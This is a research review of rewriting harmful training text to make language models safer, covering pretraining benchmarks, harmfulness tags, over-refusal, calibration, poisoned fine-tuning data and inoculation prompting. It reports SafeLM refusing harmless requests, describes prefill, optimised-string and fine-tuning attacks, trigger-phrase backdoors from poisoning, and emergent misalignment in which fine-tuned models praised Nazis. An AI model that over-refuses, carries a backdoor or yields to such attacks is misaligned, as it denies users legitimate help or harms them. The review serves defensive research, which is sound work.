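The researchers also gave the models nine standard tests. The table shows the average and four of the individual scores. TriviaQA tests knowledge of facts without offering a choice of answers, while Winogrande tests common sense with questions about what a word in a sentence refers to.

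| Pretraining data | Average of nine | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 42.8% | 27.4% | 35.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| Only text with score 0 | 42.7% | 27.1% | 34.6% | 5.7% | 58.6% |
| With rewrites | 43.5% | 28.7% | 33.0% | 7.7% | 61.2% |
| With rewrites, refusals and moral lessons | 42.9% | 28.8% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 60.6% |

Removing all the unsafe text lowered the average score by 0.1 points and the TriviaQA score by 0.6. Maini and colleagues argue that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but their scores show almost no loss for the rewrites to repair. Adding the rewrites lowered the score on TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall in the table, by another 1.6 points.

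The MMLU score rose by 1.6 points when the researchers added the rewrites. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and the usual TriviaQA test set has about 18,000, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain changes of this size. But retraining the same model with the data in a different order can also change its scores, and one score per version doesn't show by how much. The MMLU scores are all close to what guessing would give, so none of the models had learned much of what the test covers.

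Two thirds of the increase in the average, from 42.7 to 43.5, came from Winogrande and GSM8K. Each has only about 1,300 questions, so their scores vary more by chance. The GSM8K score then fell by three points when the researchers added refusals and moral lessons, which suggests that changes of two or three points on this test mean little.

A follow-up by five of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason to be cautious. The researchers again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, using the same rewrites, refusals and moral lessons. The model trained on all of this material from the start scored 12.7 per cent on TriviaQA, while the model trained on only safe text scored 6.0. In the original study, the model trained on only safe text was slightly ahead, by 34.6 to 33.3. The new scores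 are so much lower that the researchers probably gave the test differently, for instance with fewer examples in the prompt. But the direction of the effect also changed, so neither result is good evidence about how many facts the rewrites preserve.

The lower TriviaQA score in the original study could also reflect a real loss of knowledge. Rewrites for children contain fewer names and dates than ordinary web pages, and they take up training time that could have gone to those pages. But we can't tell from a general quiz like TriviaQA whether this happened.

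### Harmfulness tags

The NeurIPS abstract of *Safety Pretraining* reports a drop in attack success from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. Only part of this drop comes from rewriting, and the rest depends on labelling harmful text during pretraining and on a special way of generating answers.

The researchers inserted a tag at a random 5 per cent or so of the positions in the unsafe passages. Since the tag never appears in safe text, the model learns to predict it where the text is harmful. When the trained model writes an answer, a method called SafeBeam keeps several partial answers and extends each in different ways. At each step it discards the half of the candidates in which the tag is most likely to come next, and continues with the most probable of the others.

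| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Rewrites, refusals and moral lessons | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| The same, with tags and SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

After the mathematics training, tags and SafeBeam lowered attack success by almost 15 points, more than the rewrites did. The tags had to be present during pretraining to have this effect. With tags introduced only during instruction tuning, attack success was about 30 per cent.

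The safest model in the study was therefore trained on rewrites and on labelled harmful text. This supports labelling, but SafeBeam protects a model only when its developer controls how it generates text, because anyone who downloads the model can switch to an ordinary generation method.

### Does the model refuse too much?

A model can get a low attack success rate by refusing everything, including harmless requests. To check for this, Maini and colleagues tested models on 300 requests that sound harmful but aren't, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused. The model with safety pretraining gave more helpful answers than the one trained on raw data. Yet they mention in the paper's introduction that over-refusal had modest effects on helpfulness.

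Sam and colleagues tested ordinary requests instead. With the usual way of generating text, models that had seen the safety material early in pretraining refused slightly less often than the others. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but more of the answers they gave were helpful.

An independent test of SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, was less favourable. In *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model rated 88.7 per cent of SafeLM's answers to 300 ordinary requests as helpful, compared with 93.7 per cent for a model of the same size without the safety pretraining. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare because this was not "culturally appropriate", and an advertisement for nappies because they are a children's product.

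SafeLM also followed only 13 per cent of the prompts in a test of precise instructions, such as writing without commas, while the other model followed 27 per cent. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this to SafeLM refusing far too often. But the two models had different instruction tuning, which could easily account for some of the gap. SafeLM did better when a judge compared each model's answers with a set of reference answers. The judge preferred SafeLM's answers to the reference answers 38 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the other model.

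### Rewriting or moral instruction?

Two differences between the models make it hard to credit the rewriting itself for the drop from 43.8 to 33.6 per cent.

The rewrites explain why something is harmful, as the prompts require. A good refusal does the same, so a model trained on these texts has practised responding to harmful subjects with a warning. A neutral rewrite of the bus post would not give it that practice.

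The rewrites also change the mix of training data. They amount to over 100 billion tokens, and Sam and colleagues report that a training run of this kind uses 600 billion in total. Up to a sixth of the training data may therefore have been scripts and conversations written by Llama, which had probably learned to be cautious during its own safety training. The new model could learn this caution from Llama's writing, whatever the original pages were about.

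To separate these explanations, researchers could train one model on safe text plus neutral rewrites of the unsafe pages, without commentary. For a second model, they could replace the rewrites with the same number of tokens of harmless pages that Llama had turned into podcasts and family conversations, and for a third, with moral lessons unrelated to the unsafe pages. If the neutral rewrites alone reduced attack success, that would be evidence for detoxification. If the unrelated moral lessons worked just as well, developers could delete the unsafe pages and write lessons from scratch.

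*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* comes closer to testing neutral rewrites, and in that study deletion reduced bias more than rewriting did. But it measured preference for stereotyped sentences, while the other study measured compliance with harmful requests, so the two don't contradict each other.

### When to introduce the rewrites

Sam and colleagues varied how long a model trained on only safe text before they added the rewrites, refusals and moral lessons. They added these from the start, after 20 or 60 per cent of the training, or never.

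The model that never saw the added material was the least safe before instruction tuning. This supports the earlier finding that safe text alone isn't enough, though the comparison did not include a model trained on raw data. With ordinary text generation, the safest models before and after instruction tuning were those that started seeing the material after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. After the mathematics training, starting at 20 per cent worked best. Models that used SafeBeam generally did better if they had seen the tags from the beginning.

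A model that starts seeing rewrites and refusals later also sees fewer of them in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this material did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. It could also mean that too much of the material does harm. They introduced the rewrites together with refusals and moral lessons, so the results don't show what rewriting does alone.

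### When the harm is in the facts

Li, Tang and colleagues compared rewriting with removal using training text about invented drugs and symptoms, so they could control every fact in it. Some sentences start with a drug and state its effects, including dangerous side effects that a patient might need to know about. Others start with a dangerous symptom and name a drug that causes it, which a poisoner would want to know. The researchers counted only the second kind as harmful.

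They trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on different versions of this text and taught all of them to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked the models either by supplying the start of the answer, which makes a refusal less likely, or by first fine-tuning the model on harmless questions. An attack succeeded if the model named a correct drug.

| Treatment of the harmful sentences | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
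|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove them and all mentions of dangerous symptoms | Near 0% | Near 0% |

Rewriting did clearly worse than removal, probably because the researchers' template described the outcome as dangerous but kept the link between the symptom and the drug. Once the refusals failed, the model could still give the answer. Even with the sentences removed, the model could often work out the answer from the harmless sentences about side effects. Removing those too stopped nearly all the attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73 to 54 per cent.

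This result applies to text whose information is dangerous. If a rewriter preserves the facts in such a text, it also preserves the danger. *Deep Ignorance* likewise found that filtering works well against hazardous biological knowledge. Most offensive text is harmful for reasons other than the information it contains, so a rewrite can safely keep facts such as the departure time of the 14 bus. *Safety Pretraining* doesn't separate the two kinds of text, because its scale gives high scores to both hate speech and instructions for illegal acts.

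### Attacks on the released model

Li, Tang and colleagues also attacked SafeLM itself. They compared it with an ordinary model they had trained on educational web pages, and with a model trained on the same pages with a safety label after every passage of up to about 100 words. The table gives the share of harmful requests from two datasets, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench, that each model complied with, according to a judge.

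| Attack | Ordinary model | SafeLM | Model with regular labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker starts the answer | 64.2% | 60.9% | 7.5% |
| Optimised string of text, DirectHarm4 | 21.2% | 24.9% | 2.9% |
| Optimised string of text, AdvBench | 35.7% | 23.6% | 1.6% |

SafeLM was clearly safer than the ordinary model in only one of the three tests. It had trained on six times as much text and had different instruction tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison what the rewrites contributed. The ordinary model's web pages had also been through a quality filter that removes much unsafe text. Still, if rewriting protected strongly against deliberate attacks, the difference would probably be larger.

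The labels worked much better here, though they depend on the developer controlling both fine-tuning and the format of the prompts. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks on the labelled model succeeded 7.0 per cent of the time with that control and 79.5 per cent without it. Li, Tang and colleagues tested the labels in models with up to four billion parameters, but the rewriting experiments used models with at most 1.7 billion. Larger models may need less help to recognise a harmful request, or they may be better at working out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

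### Rewriting only the continuation

Rewriting a whole page still leaves the new model without examples of anyone responding to abusive or dangerous messages, which its users will sometimes write. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a method in which an already trained model keeps the unsafe opening of a text and rewrites only what follows, so that the new model learns to continue safely from an unsafe beginning.

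For the bus post, the training data might keep the sentence calling the people who moved the last departure idiots, and follow it with a civil reply that gives the new timetable. A developer could then train the model to predict only the reply and not the insult.

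## Does rewriting change how well calibrated a model is?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence roughly matches how often it is right. Rewriting could disturb calibration even if it kept every fact, because rewriters also change how sure a text sounds. Nobody appears to have published a calibration test of a model trained on detoxified text, so the evidence comes from related experiments.

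Rewriting could distort three separate things. The first is the probability a model assigns to a factual answer, such as 10.15 for the departure time of the last number 14 bus. The second is how certain its wording sounds, since a model that gives 10.15 a probability of only 60 per cent can still write "The last bus leaves at 10.15." The third is its estimate of how people talk, such as how many replies to a timetable change are hostile.

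### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90 per cent confidence and seven are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points. The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's N answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each 10 points wide, and calculate

ECE = Σ (|Bₖ| / N) · |acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ)|

where |Bₖ| is the number of answers in bin k, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. If the same model also gives 30 answers at 60 per cent confidence and gets 18 right, that bin has no gap. The ECE is then (10/40) × 0.20 + (30/40) × 0, or 0.05.

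A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gives every answer 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent of them right has an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) therefore separates the overall level of confidence from discrimination, which is the chance that a right answer picked at random has higher confidence than a wrong one. A developer can correct the overall level after training by dividing all the model's logits by a single number, called the temperature, but this generally can't fix poor discrimination.

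### Do rewriters preserve doubt?

A rewriter that drops "pretty sure" from the angry post about the late bus in March turns a rumour into a statement of fact. Similarity scores usually miss this kind of change. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of writing assistants, makes this point about a sentence that loses the words "some studies suggest".

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models make such changes. They had five models paraphrase 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, and a sixth model judged whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. In one case, the original listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. The last two columns of the table also cover a second task in each field, in which the models rewrote scientific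 findings as newspaper text and simplified radiology findings for patients.

| Rewriter | Science paraphrases with changed certainty | Radiology paraphrases with changed certainty | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 25.8% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 29.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 24.3% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
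| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 31.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.3% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it. Llama 3.3, which was also the rewriter in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, changed certainty most often, but raised it no more often than it lowered it.

These judgements are subjective, and human annotators agreed only weakly with each other (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judging model still matched their average rating better than a typical annotator did. When the models rewrote or summarised whole research abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of the claims, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one.

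When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty, the share of science paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. A corpus rewritten this way would sound about as certain as the original on average, but its hedges would be a less reliable guide to which claims the original writers doubted.

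Models also drop the limits of a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as "patients in the trial improved" becoming "patients improve". Summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the abstracts themselves. For Llama 3.3 the odds were 39 times as high, while summaries by the Claude models did not differ clearly from the originals. Llama can evidently avoid a general bias towards certainty and still drop the limits of a study.

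Asking models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Reducing randomness doesn't reliably help either. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of 0, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty when the models always chose the most likely word. Summaries have to leave things out, so a rewriter told to keep every detail would probably lose fewer qualifications than these figures suggest.

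### When rewriting adds doubt

Politeness can instead lead a rewriter to add hedges. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of style transfer, gives "I think you might be mistaken" as a polite version of "You are wrong". The speaker may be equally sure in both. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people hedge to be polite as well as to express doubt, and that they strengthen claims to persuade. So an angry poster's "definitely" may be a poor guide to how much the poster knows, and removing it could sometimes make the text a better one.

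Recent models may also add unsupported qualifications when they are supposed to check what they rewrite. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. No model added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish the text. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra added up to 1.3 per 100 words, depending on the type of paragraph, and retracted 8 per cent of the original claims. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, increased the qualifications by about four fifths as much.

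Two doctoral students compared a sample of these rewrites with the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. This is relevant to the prompt that Jiang and colleagues used for the 4chan messages, because an instruction to preserve true facts partly asks the rewriter to check them. A more cautious rewriter than theirs might qualify true claims as well as false ones.

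In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues deliberately added doubt by asking for disclaimers before sensitive ideas. Since their scorers also flagged about a quarter of the safe test pages, many true and harmless statements presumably got disclaimers too. A model could learn from this to doubt statements about war or illness whether or not they are true. SafeLM's refusals of harmless requests may reflect similar overcaution, but refusals don't measure the probability a model assigns to a fact.

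### Does the new model pick up the wording?

A change in the training text affects calibration only if the new model learns from it. The best evidence that models learn how people use hedges comes from *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023). The paper tested 50 phrases by adding them, one at a time, to the start of a model's answers to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's". GPT-3 was right 47 per cent of the time after phrases that expressed doubt and 40 per cent after phrases that expressed certainty. On one set of questions, accuracy was 42 per cent after "I'm certain it's" and 56 per cent after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". GPT-4 showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

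The model's accuracy didn't match the stated percentages either. After "I'm 90% sure it's", its answers on that set were right 57% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) for such phrases was between 0.30 and 0.50.

The researchers found a likely reason in training text from the Pile. In its question-and-answer forums, "I'm sure" and "It must be" occur 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occur 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People who need help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the subject often answer tentatively. A model that imitates this text would associate certainty with people who don't know the answer.

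Zhou and colleagues changed the prompts and not the training data, so the forum counts suggest an explanation but don't prove it. If that explanation is right, a rewriter that deletes hedges from answers would teach the new model to answer without hedging. The model's probability for "March" in the bus example need not change, since the post gives the same month with or without "pretty sure". That probability would be more likely to change if the rewriter removed disagreement. If eight people wrote March and two wrote April, and the rewriter changed April to March, the model would probably assign March a higher probability. It would then be overconfident if the eight people were wrong.

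Labelling offensive text probably avoids these problems because it leaves the text unchanged. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compared models trained on strings from artificial grammars, with or without labels at the start, and found no significant difference in expected calibration error on unlabelled test strings. These strings make no claims that could be true or false, so the result may not apply to a model's confidence in the claims made in real text.

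### Training on model-written text

Rewritten text could also make a model overconfident because another model wrote it. Sumit and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3,000 questions and trained on its own answers, over five rounds. They tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. But when they applied the temperature correction fitted to the starting model, the final model's average confidence was 4.9 points higher than its accuracy. On the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent.

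Training on a model's own output doesn't have to cause this. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y. Training on y changes the model in the direction of ∇ log p(y), the gradient that makes y more probable. If the answers are fair samples from the model, the average gradient is

Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, the model has no reason to become more or less confident. The experiment differed from this ideal because the model trained on each answer twice, which caused most of the change, and because the sampling method left out the least likely words, which caused the rest.

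The equation doesn't apply when a separate rewriter produces the text, because training then pulls the new model towards the rewriter's habits. Developers also often leave out unlikely wordings. Shao and colleagues kept one rewrite out of 18, and the continuations their fine-tuned models wrote became much more alike. This could be a sign of growing overconfidence, but a model can vary its wording less without being too sure of its facts.

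Other studies didn't all find overconfidence. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's answers in each round with the datasets' reference answers, its final confidence was 19 points below its accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on a dataset meant to teach self-correction, and calibration improved in Llama 2 but got worse in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Overriding Safety protections of Open-source Models* (2024) reports that training on harmful text made a model's predictions less certain than those of the original or a safety-tuned version. But lower certainty would improve the calibration of an overconfident model, so this doesn't show which version was best calibrated.

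If rewriting only raises or lowers a model's overall confidence, the damage is easy to repair. Sumit and colleagues chose a new temperature after each round so that the average entropy (spread) of the model's predictions matched that of the calibrated starting model. This method doesn't need correct answers, and for all but one of the training methods they tried, it gave an expected calibration error (ECE) within 0.01 of the ECE they got when they used correct answers.

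### How common is hostility?

Rewriting almost certainly makes a model underestimate how often people are hostile. A base model learns the proportions of its training text, and rewriting deliberately changes them. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.3 per cent of GPT-2's training data was toxic, compared with 0.6 per cent of C4. Without a prompt, GPT-2 had a 0.33 probability of producing toxic text, and their own model, trained on C4, had a probability of 0.16. The two models also differed in other ways, but further filtering of C4 lowered the rate again.

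Deletion has the same effect on tone, but it also distorts opinions. Suppose 100 people comment on a new bus timetable. Forty support it, 40 object politely and 20 object abusively.

| Treatment of the abusive comments | Comments left | Abusive | Objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100 | 20% | 60% |
| Delete | 80 | 0% | 50% |
| Rewrite, keeping every objection | 100 | 0% | 60% |
| Rewrite, losing half of the objections | 100 | 0% | 50% |

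Rewriting posts gives a more accurate picture of opinion than deleting them, but only if the rewriter preserves the opinions. Even then, it hides the fact that a third of the objectors were furious. Real rewriters do lose opinions, as happened with the 4chan message about immigration. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that when people relied heavily on a model to write an essay, the number of essays that stayed neutral on the question rose by nearly 70 per cent. Those people were writing new essays, so the result only hints at what a rewriter would do to existing posts.

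These errors matter to anyone who uses a model to predict how people will react. Social scientists already use models to simulate social media users, and the simulations get hostility wrong. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared real replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit with replies by nine models. For nearly every model, the toxicity score was among the features that best distinguished human replies from the model's.

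The models can be too toxic as well as too polite. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), about 5 per cent of real users' replies were toxic, while models that weren't given a user's past posts wrote very few toxic replies. Given past posts, the larger models often wrote replies more toxic than the examples. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated Voat, a forum similar to Reddit. The simulated comments were less toxic than the real ones, but the simulated opening posts averaged 0.116 for toxicity, against 0.031 for the real ones. A developer therefore couldn't correct such a model by multiplying its estimates by a constant.

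These studies can't show how much of the error comes from pretraining data, because prompts and fine-tuning also affect a model's tone. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats narrow, stereotyped output as a kind of miscalibration and warns that it passes into the next model's training data. Rewriting a corpus with a model can put such output there directly.

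### A feasible test

Researchers could train models with about a billion parameters from scratch on the same corpus, changing only the offensive pages. One group would get the raw pages, another ordinary text in their place, and a third neutral rewrites. A fourth would get rewrites with disclaimers, which could come from the public *Safety Pretraining* dataset. A fifth would get paraphrases that kept the insults, to show how much of any change comes from the rewriter's general habits.

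*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that one extra pass of ordinary fine-tuning can change calibration considerably, and that repeated runs give different results. The researchers should therefore train each version several times, test the base models, then fine-tune them all in the same way and test them again.

To measure factual confidence, researchers would need several thousand questions, including some about facts from the offensive pages. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the margin of error is about 3 points, which is large beside the 4.9-point change in the self-training experiment. Researchers should apply the raw-text model's best temperature to every model, then fit a separate one for each. If separate temperatures removed the differences in calibration, rewriting would have changed only the overall level of confidence. They should also word some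 questions rudely. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports that rewriting news articles in another style worsens the calibration of models that judge whether the news is fake.

To test certainty of wording, the researchers could add invented timetables to the offensive threads, with "I think" in half of the posts. A well-trained model should hedge more about the timetables that posters hedged. The researchers could also check the rewriter directly, as in *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), which tests whether automatic checks on rewritten passages detect a deliberate change in how firmly a claim is stated.

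Testing a model's estimates of hostility requires two measurements. The researchers could have each model reply to real opening posts it had never seen, then compare the share of hostile replies, and the share expressing each opinion, with what people wrote. They could also ask the model directly what share of replies would be hostile. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) draws this distinction for opinion surveys and finds that base models and fine-tuned models have different strengths. A developer would probably be happy with a model that writes few insults but accurately estimates how many insults other people would write.

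## Does rewriting work for fine-tuning data?

Developers often fine-tune a model on only a few thousand examples, so each one has far more influence than a page has in pretraining. The examples also teach the model more about how to behave than about what is true. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains a question about when the last number 14 bus leaves and the answer "10.15, moron". The model might learn the time, but it might also learn to insult people who ask questions, which matters more. A rewriter only has to delete "moron" to prevent this.

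Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. The model's compliance with a standard set of harmful requests rose from 2.1 per cent to 72.0 per cent. The harmful examples probably caused most of the increase, but Halloran and Bhatt did not test fine-tuning on the other 4,900 alone. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as the mathematics training in *Safety Pretraining* did.

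Rewriting a small dataset also takes little computing time. In one test, rewriting 800 examples took about a minute on a single graphics processor, and the whole experiment took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7.

### Rewriting poisoned examples

Halloran and Bhatt use rewriting to protect a model from poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into its training data. Some attacks create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a request contains a certain trigger phrase. Others need no trigger and make the model more willing to help with harmful requests in general.

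For each training example, open-book benign rewriting searches a collection of harmless texts for the three with the most similar embeddings. The rewriter gets these as examples of good phrasing, along with an instruction to remove any malicious intent. The aim is to make each training example more like the harmless texts nearest to it. Unlike a detoxifying rewrite, this is meant to change the content as well as the tone. A request for help in spreading a rumour about a bus driver might become a request for help in writing a complaint. Closed-book rewriting uses a similar instruction without the three texts.

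Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that the harmless texts help. They treat the rewriter as being in either a benign mode B or a malicious mode M. If c⁺ is a prompt with the retrieved texts b and c⁻ is the same prompt without them, Bayes' theorem gives

P(B | c⁺) / P(M | c⁺) = [P(b | B) / P(b | M)] · [P(B | c⁻) / P(M | c⁻)]

If the odds of the benign mode are 4 to 1 without the texts, and the texts are twice as probable in the benign mode as in the malicious one, the texts raise the odds to 8 to 1 and the probability of the benign mode from 80 to 89 per cent. But the proof assumes that the texts are more probable in the benign mode and that they affect the output only by changing the mode. A real rewriter may not meet these assumptions, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

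The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor column covers five attacks.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Backdoor attacks | Attack without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Closed-book rewriting | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| An older closed-book prompt | 42.9% | 44.4% |
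| Open-book rewriting | 30.7% | 31.1% |

A plain paraphrase worked almost as well against backdoors as an instruction to remove harm, probably because rewording a text often destroys the trigger. Paraphrasing did much less against the attack without a trigger, for which open-book rewriting was clearly the best method. The older prompt did better against that attack than Halloran and Bhatt's own closed-book prompt, so better instructions might achieve some of the gain from open-book rewriting without retrieved texts.

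Even with open-book rewriting, the models were less safe than before fine-tuning, when they complied with 13.1 per cent of the requests on average. Halloran and Bhatt did not try deleting the suspicious examples, which is the obvious alternative because a poisoned example rarely contains anything a developer wants to keep.

To check for side effects, they rewrote LIMA, a small set of instructions and good answers, and gave the fine-tuned models seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Compared with training on the original LIMA, open-book rewriting changed a model's average score by 0 to 1.5 points, while closed-book rewriting raised the averages of the two largest models by about 4 and 5 points. The harmless texts made the poisoned data safer, but they may have made ordinary data slightly less useful. Without scores from before the fine-tuning, we can't tell whether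 the rewritten data improved the models more than the original data did or just damaged them less.

### A model that rewrites its own output

In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, a model rewrites its own toxic text and then trains on both versions. It first generates text freely and flags the expressions it classifies as toxic. The 50 it flags most often become a list of warning signs. The model then continues prompts from ToxiGen. Whenever it generates a listed expression, it checks whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it and continues from the new version.

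The researchers train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization. For a prompt x, a rewrite y⁺ and a toxic original y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. The loss falls when the rewrite becomes more probable relative to the toxic version. In Shao and colleagues' fine-tuning test, by contrast, the models saw only the rewrites. A developer who has deleted the toxic originals can't use this method.

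The next table shows the percentage of continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5. The researchers also trained each model on the pairs from *ParaDetox* and *DetoxLLM*.

| Model | Untreated | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | Its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
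| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 13.7 |

The models' own pairs had an advantage because they came from ToxiGen prompts, as did the test. A fairer comparison used the same 6,000 prompts for CMD, a method in which an outside model does the rewriting. Llama 3.2's toxic share fell from 26.8 to 14.4 per cent with CMD and to 11.4 per cent with its own rewrites, so the benefit of self-rewriting looks fairly small.

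Training a model on its own pairs may do less damage to its other abilities, though. Qwen2.5's accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.5 to 63.2 per cent after training on its own pairs, but fell to about 58 per cent with either of the other datasets. According to the researchers, training on outside data can introduce additional knowledge, which may lower a model's performance.

The rewrites had an average similarity of 0.79 to the originals, compared with 0.93 for the human rewrites in *ParaDetox*. The model itself wrote the originals, so there was little new information to lose, but in pretraining data a similarity this low would suggest lost facts.

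### Changing the instruction instead of the text

Instead of rewriting a bad answer, a developer may be able to change the question so that the answer is acceptable. The evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after this fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions.

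In another version of the original study's data, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that unrequested flaws imply a malicious assistant, and that a legitimate request gives the flaws an innocent explanation.

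Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. The developer leaves the bad answers unchanged, adds an instruction that asks for them during training, and removes the instruction afterwards. Two groups published the idea in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. The researchers point out that a developer could instead have a model rewrite the answers in English, but adding the instruction is simpler.

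They also trained models on the insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This almost eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code. An inoculation seems to block only the trait it describes. If a model were trained on offensive text with an instruction to be hateful, it might avoid a general change in character but still pick up the swearing.

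The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the method on abuse in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They took 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people argue about each other's opinions. The replies had an average harassment score of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group then trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to write replies like these, adding instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post".

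Four of the five instructions tested made the finished model less abusive than ordinary training followed by a request to be respectful. Its replies also became slightly more persuasive, although the judge was another language model and may rate polite arguments higher. The instruction that failed was to write a response that would "trigger a moderation API", which describes the abuse only indirectly. The study did not compare inoculation with rewriting the replies. Unlike rewriting, inoculation leaves the text unchanged, so it can't lose facts, dialect or the writer's point.

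Wichers and colleagues explain the method with a simple model. Let T₀ be how strongly the untrained model shows a trait when it gets the added instruction, and T* how strongly the training data shows it. Training then changes the trait in ordinary use by about

k · (T* − T₀)

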